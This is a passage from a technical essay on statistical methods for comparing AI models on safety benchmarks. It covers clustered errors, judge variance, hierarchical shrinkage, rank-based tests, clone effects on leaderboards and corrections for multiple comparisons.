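Here s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group. If items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, made from 100 requests in ten wordings each, and a model's safe-response rate is 95 per cent. The simple margin of error is 1.4 points. If all ten wordings of a request always get the same score, the test contains only 100 independent results and the margin is 4.3 points. If scores for wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is about 3.2 points. Miller found corrections of similar size with Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one on a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times on a set of mathematics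 problems in several languages.

The correction is reliable only with a fair number of groups. In simulations with small clustered tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered confidence intervals still contained the true value less often than they should. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every test size.

### The judge

Adding items does not correct a judge's errors. Messing, whose salary for the work came from MLCommons, examined the judge's effect on a small sample from AILuminate. Three judge models rated 141 answers from four models to 36 demonstration prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average safety score. The share rose to 73 per cent when it included how judges disagreed about particular items and reacted to different instructions. Differences between items within a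 hazard contributed 20.8 per cent, and random variation between reruns contributed less than 0.5 per cent.

Most of the answers were plainly safe, and the disagreement was over the roughly 6 per cent that were borderline. Messing predicts that using three judges and three sets of instructions would cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. A full design with eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the basic test and reduce the error by only another 5 per cent.

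Those figures describe the uncertainty of an average score. A comparison suffers mainly when one judge is kinder to A's style of answer and another to B's, which Messing's analysis does not separate out. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect with 350,000 judgments on general chat benchmarks. With one judge and unlimited items, the reliability of the scores cannot rise above

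variance between models / (variance between models + variance from model–judge disagreement)

Reliability here means the share of variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between models, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. On MT-Bench, a chat test, the limit on reliability was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and just under 0.80 with only the six current judges. On three other sets of prompts, the limit with those six judges was between 0.83 and 0.93. A single judge may therefore be good enough, but researchers can't tell without trying others.

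Asking the judge to pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring each one, raised the limit to 0.99. It also introduced a bias, since a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Safety judges usually mark an answer as pass or fail, so Anand's numbers may not hold for them, but the formula applies to any judge that scores answers one at a time.

Adding more judges to a panel does not fix a mistake they all share. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on raw judge scores. The software it introduces uses prediction-powered inference, which compares the judge's scores with people's scores on a smaller sample and uses the differences to correct the estimate and widen its interval.

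### Other items or other tasks

The mean over a suite has no simple standard error when the tasks differ in size and scoring. Longjohn and colleagues describe how to estimate its uncertainty with the bootstrap, which resamples the existing data. For each task, a program draws as many items as the task contains, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the task scores and their mean. It repeats the whole process thousands of times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. To keep the benefit of pairing, the program should use the same drawn items for both models.

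With 200 items in each task of the invented suite, the interval for A's lead over B is about 5.9 to 11.3 points, even without the benefit of pairing. So A would almost certainly lead again on new prompts for the same five tasks.

Resampling the tasks themselves gives a much less certain answer. A's leads on the five tasks are −1, −1, −1, 28 and 18 points. Five tasks drawn with replacement will include neither of the last two in 7.8 per cent of draws, and B then comes out ahead. The resulting interval runs from −1 to about 20 points. Even this is probably too narrow, because every draw reuses the same five numbers. A standard t-interval, which allows for the small sample, runs from about −8 to 26.

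More prompts would barely help. If m tasks have n items each, the variance of the difference between two means is roughly

(variance of the true difference between tasks + item variance / n) / m

In the invented suite, the standard error across tasks is 6.1 points. With unlimited items in each of the five tasks, it would be 5.9.

An interval computed by redrawing tasks can be too narrow. Model C scores exactly one point below A on every task, so every draw gives the same one-point difference and the interval has no width. Yet with 200 items per task and no benefit from pairing, the margin from the items alone is 2.4 points. Real results are rarely this regular, but a few tasks can agree by chance, so the interval over items is worth reporting too.

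Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues made the best-known comparison of the two kinds of resampling in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023; presented at NAACL in June 2024). They used an early HELM suite of 16 capability tasks, which HELM calls scenarios, and 37 models that are now long out of date. They drew 1,000 resamples at each level and checked how the ranking changed.

The ranking stayed nearly the same when only a tenth of the roughly 65,000 items were used, and with one in 400 the models still fell into the same small groups. Changing the tasks had a large effect. The reliability of the 16-task selection was low, and another equally reasonable selection would quite likely have produced a different ranking and winner. The top two models swapped places in about 22 per cent of resamples. When Perlitz and colleagues counted the 40 datasets behind the 16 tasks separately, the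 figure fell to 14 per cent.

Neighbouring models often swapped places even when the resamples used the full number of items. But for models two places apart, a quarter of the items was enough to keep the error rate below 5 per cent. The suite ranked models by mean win rate, which Perlitz and colleagues also found to depend on which other models took part. A suite that averages scores might therefore be more stable. The conference version, *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2024), compares relying on 16 datasets with drawing conclusions about psychology from 16 people, and HELM Safety has only five tasks.

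One can reasonably object to resampling tasks at all, because it treats them as a random sample from some larger collection when designers pick them on purpose. Perlitz and colleagues accept that the method would make little sense for a suite that covered every known capability or followed a theory. MLCommons could argue that uncertainty about other hazards is irrelevant because its 12 hazards are the ones it cares about. That is a good defence of a claim about those 12 hazards, but it does not support the claim that one model is simply "safer", which is how most people will read the ranking. Intervals also do not correct for bias from a developer choosing the tasks after seeing the results.

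### Sharing information between tasks

An analyst with a short task has two obvious options. One is to take the task's own rate at face value, however noisy it is. The other is to ignore the task and use the model's overall rate. A hierarchical model is a compromise between them. In its simplest form, for one AI model and several tasks, it is

yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

logit(pⱼ) = μ + uⱼ

uⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

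In the first line, task j produces yⱼ safe answers out of nⱼ, with a true safe-response rate of pⱼ. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), converts a rate between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any real value. On that scale, μ is the model's general level of safety and uⱼ is how far task j departs from it. The standard deviation τ describes how much tasks typically differ, and the analyst estimates it from all the tasks together.

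The model pulls each task's estimate towards the general level, and pulls hardest where there are few items. Statisticians call this shrinkage. On the percentage scale, the estimate is roughly

w × (task's own rate) + (1 − w) × (general level), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Suppose a model's general level is 90 per cent, tasks typically differ by 5 points, and one task comes out at 70 per cent:

| Items in the task | Weight on its own rate | Estimate |
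|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 72% |

Strong shrinkage is often right for short tasks. A model that is safe 90 per cent of the time will fail six or more items in about 1 per cent of 20-item tests, so a table with hundreds of cells will contain several such results by luck.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute in *HiBayES*, with software. They designed it for expensive tests of AI agents, which may have fewer than 20 results per task, and argue that Miller's methods need too much data for these tests. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47 per cent on 1,257 coding items and 84 per cent on 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the answers gives about 78 per cent, because most of the items test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate lies about midway between the two scores, with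 an interval wide enough to reflect the gap between them.

NIST recommends a related technique, generalized linear mixed models, and tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, with similar central estimates. The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions about the data, which the technique offers some ways to check.

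Bayesian versions also need a prior, which can decide the result. In a simulated example from Longjohn and colleagues, two models score exactly 50 per cent on two long tasks, while on a third task of 200 items model B gets 115 right and model A gets 100. The bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero, but their hierarchical model correctly finds B better. However, its prior already favoured B, by 52.5 per cent to 50, and had the weight of about 4,000 imagined answers per task. Good prior knowledge can therefore help detect a real difference, but an analyst who favours one model could also choose a prior that produces the desired result.

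In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues also say that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule needs care when one model has few results. A model with only 20 results might have an interval from 60 to 95 per cent, which would contain a well-tested model's interval from 80 to 84 per cent. The first interval is wide because 20 results are too few to show how safe the model is. To show that two models are equivalent, an analyst should first decide how large a difference would matter, and then check that the interval for the difference between them excludes anything larger.

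The most serious risk for safety testing is that shrinkage hides a real outlier. The equations assume that a model's departures from its general level all come from one bell curve. That assumption fails if a developer trained a model carefully against eleven hazards and forgot the twelfth. If the forgotten task has 20 items and the model fails six of them, the shrinkage shown in the table above raises its estimated score from an alarming 70 per cent to an unremarkable 86. A prior that favours small differences between tasks can make this worse. In their worked examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts 95 per cent of its weight on a τ below 0.2, which for a model near 90 per cent means that tasks differ by less than two points. Thousands of items can override such a prior, but 20 may be too few.

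Analysts can replace the bell curve with a distribution that allows occasional extreme values, and print the raw rate beside the shrunken one. The surest remedy is to write more items for the suspicious task. If the model is safe on 900 of the next 1,000 items, the first result was probably bad luck. If it is safe on only 700, the problem will still be visible after any reasonable amount of shrinkage.

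## Mean ranks and the tests built on them

Ranking uses only the order of the models on each task, so it needs no common scale and doesn't assume that a percentage point is worth the same on every task. It also limits the effect of one extreme score, because a model can do no worse than last place.

In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) recommended using ranks to compare classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. The same formulas work for comparing AI models across safety tasks instead of classifiers across datasets.

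### From scores to ranks

On each task, the best of k models gets rank 1 and the worst gets rank k. Tied models share the average of the places they occupy, so two models that tie for first place both get 1.5. A model's mean rank over m tasks is

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

where r₁ to rₘ are its ranks on the separate tasks. A lower mean rank is better.

The mean win rate carries the same information if there are no ties. A model with rank r on a task beats k − r of the other k − 1 models, so

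mean win rate = (k − R) / (k − 1)

The mean rank is also a rescaled Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. Each task acts as a voter and the k models are the candidates. A task gives k − 1 points to the model it ranks first, k − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero for the last. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into lists of numbers, uses the Borda count directly.

This equivalence fails when models tie. Perlitz and colleagues count a tie as a win for neither model, while *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* counts it as a win for both. Suppose nine of ten models get a perfect score on a task. Each of the nine has a win rate of 11 per cent under the first rule and 100 per cent under the second, which puts the tenth model much further behind. Perfect scores are common in safety testing, so a suite that uses win rates should come with a published rule for ties.

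The invented models have these mean ranks:

| Model | Mean rank, A and B only | Mean rank, all three | Mean win rate, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.70 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| C | – | 2.6 | 0.20 |

B leads when only A and B are compared, because it wins three of the five tasks. Adding C puts A in the lead, even though the scores of A and B have not changed.

### The Friedman test

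Ranks always produce some order, even among equally safe models. The Friedman test asks whether the mean ranks lie further apart than chance would explain. Its null hypothesis is that every order of the models is equally likely on each task, which gives every model an expected mean rank of (k + 1)/2. The test statistic adds up the squared distances from that value:

χ² = 12m / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (R − (k + 1)/2)²

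The sum runs over the models. In the example, each model's expected mean rank is 2, and the statistic is 5 × (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.6²) = 2.8. Comparing this with the usual chi-squared distribution, with k − 1 degrees of freedom, gives a p-value of about 0.25.

That reference distribution is an approximation, and Demšar advises using it only with more than ten tasks and more than five models. Few safety suites have that many tasks. Three models can be ranked on five tasks in 7,776 ways, and counting those at least as uneven as the observed rankings gives an exact p-value of about 0.37. Neither the approximation nor the exact count gives good evidence that the three models differ.

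Demšar prefers a later version of the statistic by Iman and Davenport, because Friedman's own version finds too few real differences:

F = (m − 1)χ² / (m(k − 1) − χ²)

For the invented models F is 1.56, with a p-value of about 0.27.

In all these versions, the sample size is the number of tasks. Five tasks with 20,000 items each give the same p-value as five tasks with 200 each if the models rank in the same order on each task. The test is therefore used to judge whether other tasks would rank the models similarly, and it treats each task's ranking as reliable.

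### The Nemenyi test and its diagram

A significant Friedman result shows only that some models differ. To find out which, Demšar recommends a post-hoc test, meaning a test of individual pairs that follows an overall test. In the Nemenyi test, two models differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q √(k(k + 1) / 6m)

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two mean ranks when all orderings of the models are equally likely. The multiplier q keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding among all the comparisons, at about 5 per cent. The value of q is 2.343 for three models, 2.850 for six and 3.164 for ten.

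For the three invented models, the critical difference is 1.48. The largest gap in mean rank, between A and C, is 1.0, so the Nemenyi test would not find a significant difference between them even though A beats C on every task. A gap of one place on every task becomes significant with 11 tasks when three models are compared, but needs 184 tasks when ten are compared.

Demšar also introduced the critical difference diagram to display the results. It places the models along a line by mean rank, with the best on the right, and draws a bar across any group in which no two models differ significantly. His example compares four versions of a program called C4.5 on 14 datasets:

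| Version | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.14 |
| Setting cf tuned | 2.89 |
| Setting m tuned | 2.00 |
| Both tuned | 1.96 |

The Friedman test shows a significant difference, with an F of 3.69 against a threshold of 2.85. But the best and worst versions differ by only 1.18 in mean rank, less than the critical difference of 1.25, so a diagram would join all four versions with one bar to show that no pair differs significantly. The post-hoc test is weaker than the overall test and could not identify which versions differ.

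Demšar then relaxes the error rate to 10 per cent, which lowers the critical difference to 1.12. The diagram now has two overlapping bars, one joining the standard version to the version with cf tuned, and the other joining the version with cf tuned to the two best. The data are too weak to show which group the version with cf tuned belongs to, and Demšar calls it "statistical nonsense" to say that it belongs to both. For the same reason, a bar across several AI models does not show that they are equally safe.

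### How a weaker model changes the order

Model C ranks directly behind A on every task. On tasks 1 to 3, B keeps first place. On tasks 4 and 5, C pushes B from second place to third. A never loses to C, so A's mean rank does not change.

Each further copy that is slightly weaker than the last adds 0.4 to B's mean rank, while A stays at 1.6. With enough tasks, the copies can make the difference significant. For example, if B wins 15 of 25 tasks, A wins the other 10, and A's developer enters eight weaker copies that always finish directly behind A, B's mean rank rises to 4.6. The gap of 3.0 exceeds the critical difference for ten models, which is 2.71. Under the Nemenyi test, A would be rated significantly safer than B, although B beat A on most of the tasks.

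B's developer could do the same by entering a copy of B that loses to B on every task but still beats A on tasks 1 to 3. B's mean rank would stay at 1.4, and A's would worsen to 2.2. Both developers therefore benefit from entering more versions of their own models, without making any of them safer.

Mean ranks lack a property that voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this property, the order of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two against each other, so a third candidate cannot reverse it.

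A cleverer formula cannot give ranks this property without losing another. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no rule based only on rankings can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of rankings from the voters
- always produce a complete and consistent order
- put one candidate above another whenever every voter does
- satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives
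- prevent a single voter from dictating the result

Mean ranks violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to mean scores because they use the size of each difference as well as its direction, but mean scores require the tests to share a common scale, which mean ranks do not.

Another option is to compare the models two at a time and rank the one that does better on a majority of tasks above the other. This satisfies independence but can fail to produce an order. If three tasks rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tasks to one. Such cycles may be uncommon in practice. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* looked for them at the top of two capability suites and found that in each, one model beat every other by a majority.

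*Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines when real results have enough structure to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. It reports a "single-peaked" pattern in HELM's results on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. This means the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each task, one model ranks first and the ranks fall with distance from it in either direction. Majority comparisons between the models then cannot form a cycle.

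*Metritocracy* (2025) credits Zhang and Hardt with an Arrow-style result for benchmarks, showing that the more the tasks disagree about which models are best, the more an irrelevant model can change the order of the others. Safety suites often mix tasks that reward refusal with tasks that penalise over-refusal, so some disagreement is part of the design, and their rankings may be more sensitive to irrelevant models as a result.

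### When the other models decide what is significant

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that the pool of algorithms affects the significance test as well as the order. They give better algorithms higher rank numbers, but the figures below use the convention that 1 is best.

Their first example has 20 datasets. A scores 50 on the first ten and 80 on the others, while B scores 80 and then 50. The two are exactly level, and any standard test of A against B gives a p-value of 1. Then three more algorithms join:

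| Algorithm | Score on datasets 1–10 | Score on datasets 11–20 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 1.5 |

B beats A by 30 points on each of the first ten datasets and loses to A by 30 points on each of the other ten. On the first ten, C, D and E all score between A and B, so A ranks four places behind B. On the other ten, none of them does, so B ranks only one place behind A. The mean ranks of A and B are now 1.5 places apart, which is more than the critical difference of 1.4, so B counts as significantly better under the test.

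In the second example, B is better than A and would beat it on about 86 per cent of datasets, but the other algorithms hide the difference. C, D and E are far better than both. Over 20 datasets, the test has a power of 0.94 when it compares only A and B, because B needs just 15 wins to reach significance, but a power of 0.046 when all five are ranked together, because B then has to win on all 20. C, D and E almost always take the first three places, which leaves A and B only one place apart, but the formula assumes that they could be anywhere from first to fifth. A safety comparison that includes three excellent models could similarly miss a large difference between two poor ones.

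Benavoli and colleagues also tested seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared naive Bayes with a more elaborate version, hidden naive Bayes, in ten pools, each containing that pair and a different two of the other five classifiers. The pair differed significantly in seven of the ten pools. For four of the 21 possible pairs of classifiers, whether the difference was significant depended on the pool.

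A more basic objection is that the standard error in the critical difference assumes every order of the models is equally likely, but researchers run the post-hoc test only after the Friedman test has rejected that assumption. If one model clearly differs from the rest and the rest are equal, the test can wrongly find a difference among the equal ones more often than the intended limit of 5 per cent. A comparison that includes one deliberately unsafe model for reference might meet this condition.

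Benavoli and colleagues recommend replacing the Nemenyi test with one that uses only the two models being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for the two naive Bayes classifiers in every pool.

### Real leaderboards

Many researchers accepted that advice about the test but kept ordering their diagrams by mean rank. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) showed the possible consequences using published results on 108 datasets from time-series classification, which assigns sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats, to categories. Critical difference diagrams are used throughout that field.

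Two strong methods, DrCIF and InceptionTime, swapped places when one other entry in the comparison changed. InceptionTime, a neural network, ranked higher when the pool included ResNet, a weaker neural network. DrCIF, which looks at intervals within the sequence, ranked higher when STSF, a weaker interval method, replaced ResNet. The difference between the two leaders also changed from non-significant to significant under the Wilcoxon test, because the usual correction for many comparisons also depends on the pool.

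Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues made weakened copies of methods by blending each method's accuracies with those of a poorer one. TS-CHIEF ranked above DrCIF when the pool included a weakened copy of TS-CHIEF, but DrCIF ranked significantly above TS-CHIEF when they replaced that copy with a weakened copy of DrCIF. They recommend ordering methods by a statistic that does not depend on the other methods in the comparison, and use the mean score in their display.

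Perlitz and colleagues found the same effect in the early HELM suite, which used the mean win rate. The top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places when the researchers removed a weaker model, Cohere Medium, even though nobody had tried to game the result. Developers often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths, and the largest usually beats the smaller ones on nearly everything, so Perlitz and colleagues expect such reversals to be normal.

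HELM Safety averages scores instead, but its published results show what mean ranks would have done. The table uses the six models and five tasks from version 1.16.0, first with all six models and then without the two open-weight ones, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek R1:

| Model | Mean score | Mean rank among six | Mean rank among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
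| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 3.7 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 4.6 | – |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a better mean rank than Gemini 2.5 Pro among all six models, but Gemini is slightly ahead when only the closed models are compared. Claude beat DeepSeek R1 on all five tasks and Gemini beat it on three, so removing R1 favours Gemini. The gap among the closed models is only 0.1 places, and the published scores have two decimals, so rounding could have determined which model is ahead. The mean scores of Claude and Gemini differ by 0.06 in both comparisons.

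These results also show that a rank test can detect little with five tasks. The critical difference for six models is 3.37 places, which is more than the 3.1 places between the mean ranks of GPT-5 and Grok 4. A critical difference diagram would therefore join all six models with one bar, even though GPT-5 scored 0.98 on HarmBench and Grok 4 scored 0.40.

### Voting rules and cloned models

Elections have a similar problem when near-identical candidates stand. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives the standard definition, which Tideman proposed in 1987. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone can change the result only by replacing the winner with another clone from the same group. Models A and C are clones because B never finishes between them.

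*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) notes that the Borda count fails this test. Mean ranks and mean win rates therefore fail it too. Instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs both pass. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places. In the invented suite, B has three first places, A has two and C has none, so C is removed first and B then beats A by three tasks to two. Ranked Pairs accepts the majority results one at a time, starting with the most decisive, and skips any that would create a cycle. It accepts A over C (five tasks to none), then B over A and B over C (three to two each), which gives the ranking B, A, C. Both rules choose B whether or not C is included.

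Another candidate is the Kemeny rule, which picks the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the tasks' rankings. *Metritocracy* reports that earlier researchers proposed the Borda count as an approximation to it. The two rules give different orders for the invented models, because the Borda order A, B, C has five disagreements and the order B, A, C has only four.

Models in the same family are rarely perfect clones, because another developer's model will finish between them on some tasks. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) tested several rules on near-clones, using judges' rankings from figure skating and votes from public deliberation. Even instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs could change their result when a near-clone was removed, but this became less likely the closer the two candidates were to perfect clones. The rates may not carry over to language models. The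 pattern suggests that these rules would protect well against a developer who submits almost identical copies, but less well against one who releases a varied family.

Both rules resist clones, but that does not make B the correct choice. They choose B because it wins three tasks by one point each, and, like mean ranks, they ignore the size of its losses, which are 28 and 18 points.

### Small wins and large losses

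Model B scores 60 on task 4 and finishes last. Its mean rank would be the same if it had scored 86, just one point behind C, or if it had scored zero. Ranks discard the size of the gap, which anyone worried about severe failures needs to know.

A bad failure may lower a model's rank more in a larger pool, but only if other models score between its actual score and the score it would otherwise have had. Near the ceiling, where many safety scores lie, a dozen models may fall within two percentage points, so a few answers can move a model ten places. At the bottom of the table, a model may score 30 points below the next one and drop only one place. Ranks can therefore exaggerate differences that are mostly noise and understate ones that matter.

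The invented example is fragile for this reason. Suppose each task has 200 items and the rates in the table are the models' true rates. If the models were tested again, B would beat A on each of the first three tasks a little more than 60 per cent of the time. B must win all three to lead the two-model comparison, which would happen only about one time in four. A would almost certainly still lead on the mean.

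### When ranks have the advantage

The argument for ranks is strongest when nobody can say how a point on one task compares with a point on another. Suppose the rubric for task 4 fails any answer with the slightest lapse, while the rubric for task 1 fails only answers that would help someone do serious harm. B's 28-point loss on task 4 could then mean less than its one-point lead on task 1, but a mean would still count it 28 times as heavily. Ranks count the two results equally, as one loss and one win. This is also a judgement about their importance, but it doesn't depend on how strict the rubrics are. HELM originally adopted the mean win rate because its tasks used different metrics.

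Demšar also objects that a mean lets strong results compensate for weak ones. He generally prefers methods that do well on as many problems as possible. That preference makes sense when choosing an all-purpose classifier, but it is less convincing for safety, where a total failure on one kind of harm might be a good reason to reject a model.

Ranking also loses less statistical power than one might expect. Friedman compared his test with analysis of variance, the standard method for raw scores, on 56 problems. The two mostly agreed, but only analysis of variance found a significant difference in two cases, and only the Friedman test did in four.

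More surprisingly, the mean win rate can be the hardest aggregate to game by training on the test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* applied its count of the tasks a developer must train on to every model in two capability suites, assuming perfect scores on the chosen tasks and no change on the others. The table shows the medians:

| Aggregate | MMLU (57 tasks, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
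|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of tasks | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

When models are compared by mean score, large gains on a few tasks can make up for deficits on others. A win rate caps the gain on each task at first place, so a model must improve on almost every task.

The advantage is less clear for models that are already close to the top, whose developers are the most likely to cheat. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer could bring 0.49 per cent of models to first place under the mean win rate, compared with 0.98 per cent under the mean and 0.33 per cent under majority comparisons. In the invented suite, C needs only five extra points to lead on the mean. To lead on mean rank it has to win two tasks, but three extra points on each of tasks 1 and 2 would be enough.

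These calculations also assume a fixed pool of models. A developer who can enter extra models may not need to train on the test, since adding weaker copies of a model can raise its position. Organizers can reduce this risk by choosing the pool before anyone sees the results and admitting one model per developer, but their choice of developers can still affect which of two models ranks higher. HELM's 2025 capabilities leaderboard replaced the mean win rate with the mean score because win rates depended on the pool and were too sensitive to small changes in the scores.

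## Pairwise tests and corrections for many comparisons

Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of models separately, so that other models don't affect the result. They recommend either the sign test, which counts wins, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes some account of the size of the wins. But comparing every pair in a large suite means running hundreds of tests, and the usual corrections for running so many make each result depend on the other models again.

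### The sign test and the Wilcoxon test

The sign test treats each task as the toss of a fair coin. If neither model is safer, each should win about half the tasks. The p-value is the probability that m tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed wins:

p = 2 × P(at least w heads in m tosses), or 1 if that is larger

Here w is the number of wins for the model that won more tasks. B beats A on three tasks and loses on two, which is the most even split possible with five tasks, so p is 1. Demšar divides tied tasks equally between the models instead of dropping them, because ties support the null hypothesis.

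The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction. The smallest gets rank 1, and equal differences share the average of their ranks:

| Task | A minus B | Rank of the difference | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | B |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | B |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | B |
| 4 | +28 | 5 | A |
| 5 | +18 | 4 | A |

Adding the ranks of the tasks each model won then gives rank sums of 9 for A and 6 for B. If the models were equally safe, each difference could just as easily have favored the other model, so all 32 patterns of wins and losses would be equally likely. In 26 of them the rank sums are at least as far apart as 9 and 6, so p is 26/32, or about 0.81. A paired t-test, which uses the differences themselves, gives a p of about 0.23.

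The Wilcoxon test only partly accounts for the size of the differences. Its p-value would be the same if A had won task 4 by three points and task 5 by two. It is still usually more powerful than the sign test. In Demšar's C4.5 example, tuning the setting m improved the program on ten of 14 datasets, made it worse on two and left two unchanged. The rank sums are 93 and 12, and the difference is significant because 12 is below the critical value of 21. The sign test splits the two ties evenly and counts 11 wins to 3, which gives an exact p-value of 0.057.

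The Wilcoxon test's extra power depends on an assumption. Benavoli and colleagues explain that it requires the differences to be symmetrically distributed, while the sign test does not. Safety results can easily break this assumption, since a model may win many tasks by a little and lose a few by a lot. If the invented suite had 125 tasks, 25 with each of the five differences in the table, the sign test would find B significantly better (p ≈ 0.03) and the Wilcoxon test would find A significantly better (p ≈ 0.006). The tests disagree because B wins more often but A wins by more, so an analyst should decide which matters before choosing a test.

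### How many tasks a verdict needs

A beats C on all five tasks, the most one-sided result possible, but both tests give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. The smallest possible two-sided p-value for m tasks is 2/2ᵐ, so neither test can show a significant difference at the 0.05 level with fewer than six tasks. Demšar's table of critical values lists five wins out of five as significant at that level, but the entry matches an approximation, not the exact count.

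Correcting for many comparisons makes the problem much worse. The first version of HELM Safety compared 24 models, which make 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, so a pair would need a p-value of at most 0.00018. No pair can reach that with fewer than 14 tasks, and HELM Safety has five. With 14 tasks, the safer model has to win every one. With the sign test, it can lose one and still pass only if the suite has at least 18 tasks. MIT's *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* (2015) gives the general rule that a test can never reject the null hypothesis if its smallest possible p-value is above the corrected threshold.

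Contreras's comparison of 20 models on ten tasks would have the same problem. A Bonferroni correction for its 190 pairs lowers the threshold to 0.00026, but the smallest p-value either test can give with ten tasks is 0.002. Neither test could therefore show a significant difference between any two models, whatever their scores.

These limits apply only when the tasks are the sample. An analyst can instead compare two models within one task, using the items as the sample. For pass-or-fail answers, McNemar's test does this by applying the sign test to the items on which the models disagree. In the earlier 1,000-item example, only A was safe on 5 items and only B was safe on 15, which gives a p-value of 0.041. This result suggests that B would also be safer on similar prompts, but it does not show that B would be safer on other tasks.

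### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

A test at the 0.05 level has a 5 per cent chance of a false finding when there is no real difference. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, calculate that 100 independent tests have a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one false finding if there are no real differences. There are three common ways to correct for this. Let c be the number of comparisons and α the error rate the analyst accepts, usually 0.05.

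- **Bonferroni** accepts a difference if its p-value is at most α/c.
- **Holm** starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with α/c, then the next with α/(c − 1), then α/(c − 2) and so on. It stops at the first failure and rejects that comparison and all later ones.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** also orders the p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most jα/c, and accepts that difference and all those with smaller p-values.

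Suppose a developer compares a new model with four rivals and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.045:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0125, pass | 0.0125, pass | 0.0125, pass |
| 0.015 | 0.0125, fail | 0.0167, pass | 0.0250, pass |
| 0.030 | 0.0125, fail | 0.0250, fail | 0.0375, pass |
| 0.045 | 0.0125, fail | not reached | 0.0500, pass |

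The same evidence gives one, two or four findings, depending on the method. Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding, at or below 5 per cent, regardless of how the comparisons depend on one another. Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity.

Benjamini–Hochberg finds more differences because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling False Discovery Rate*, define this as the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of null hypotheses rejected and V is the number of those that are true. The ratio is set to zero if no hypotheses are rejected. An analyst who declares 100 differences at a 5 per cent rate should therefore expect up to about five to be false.

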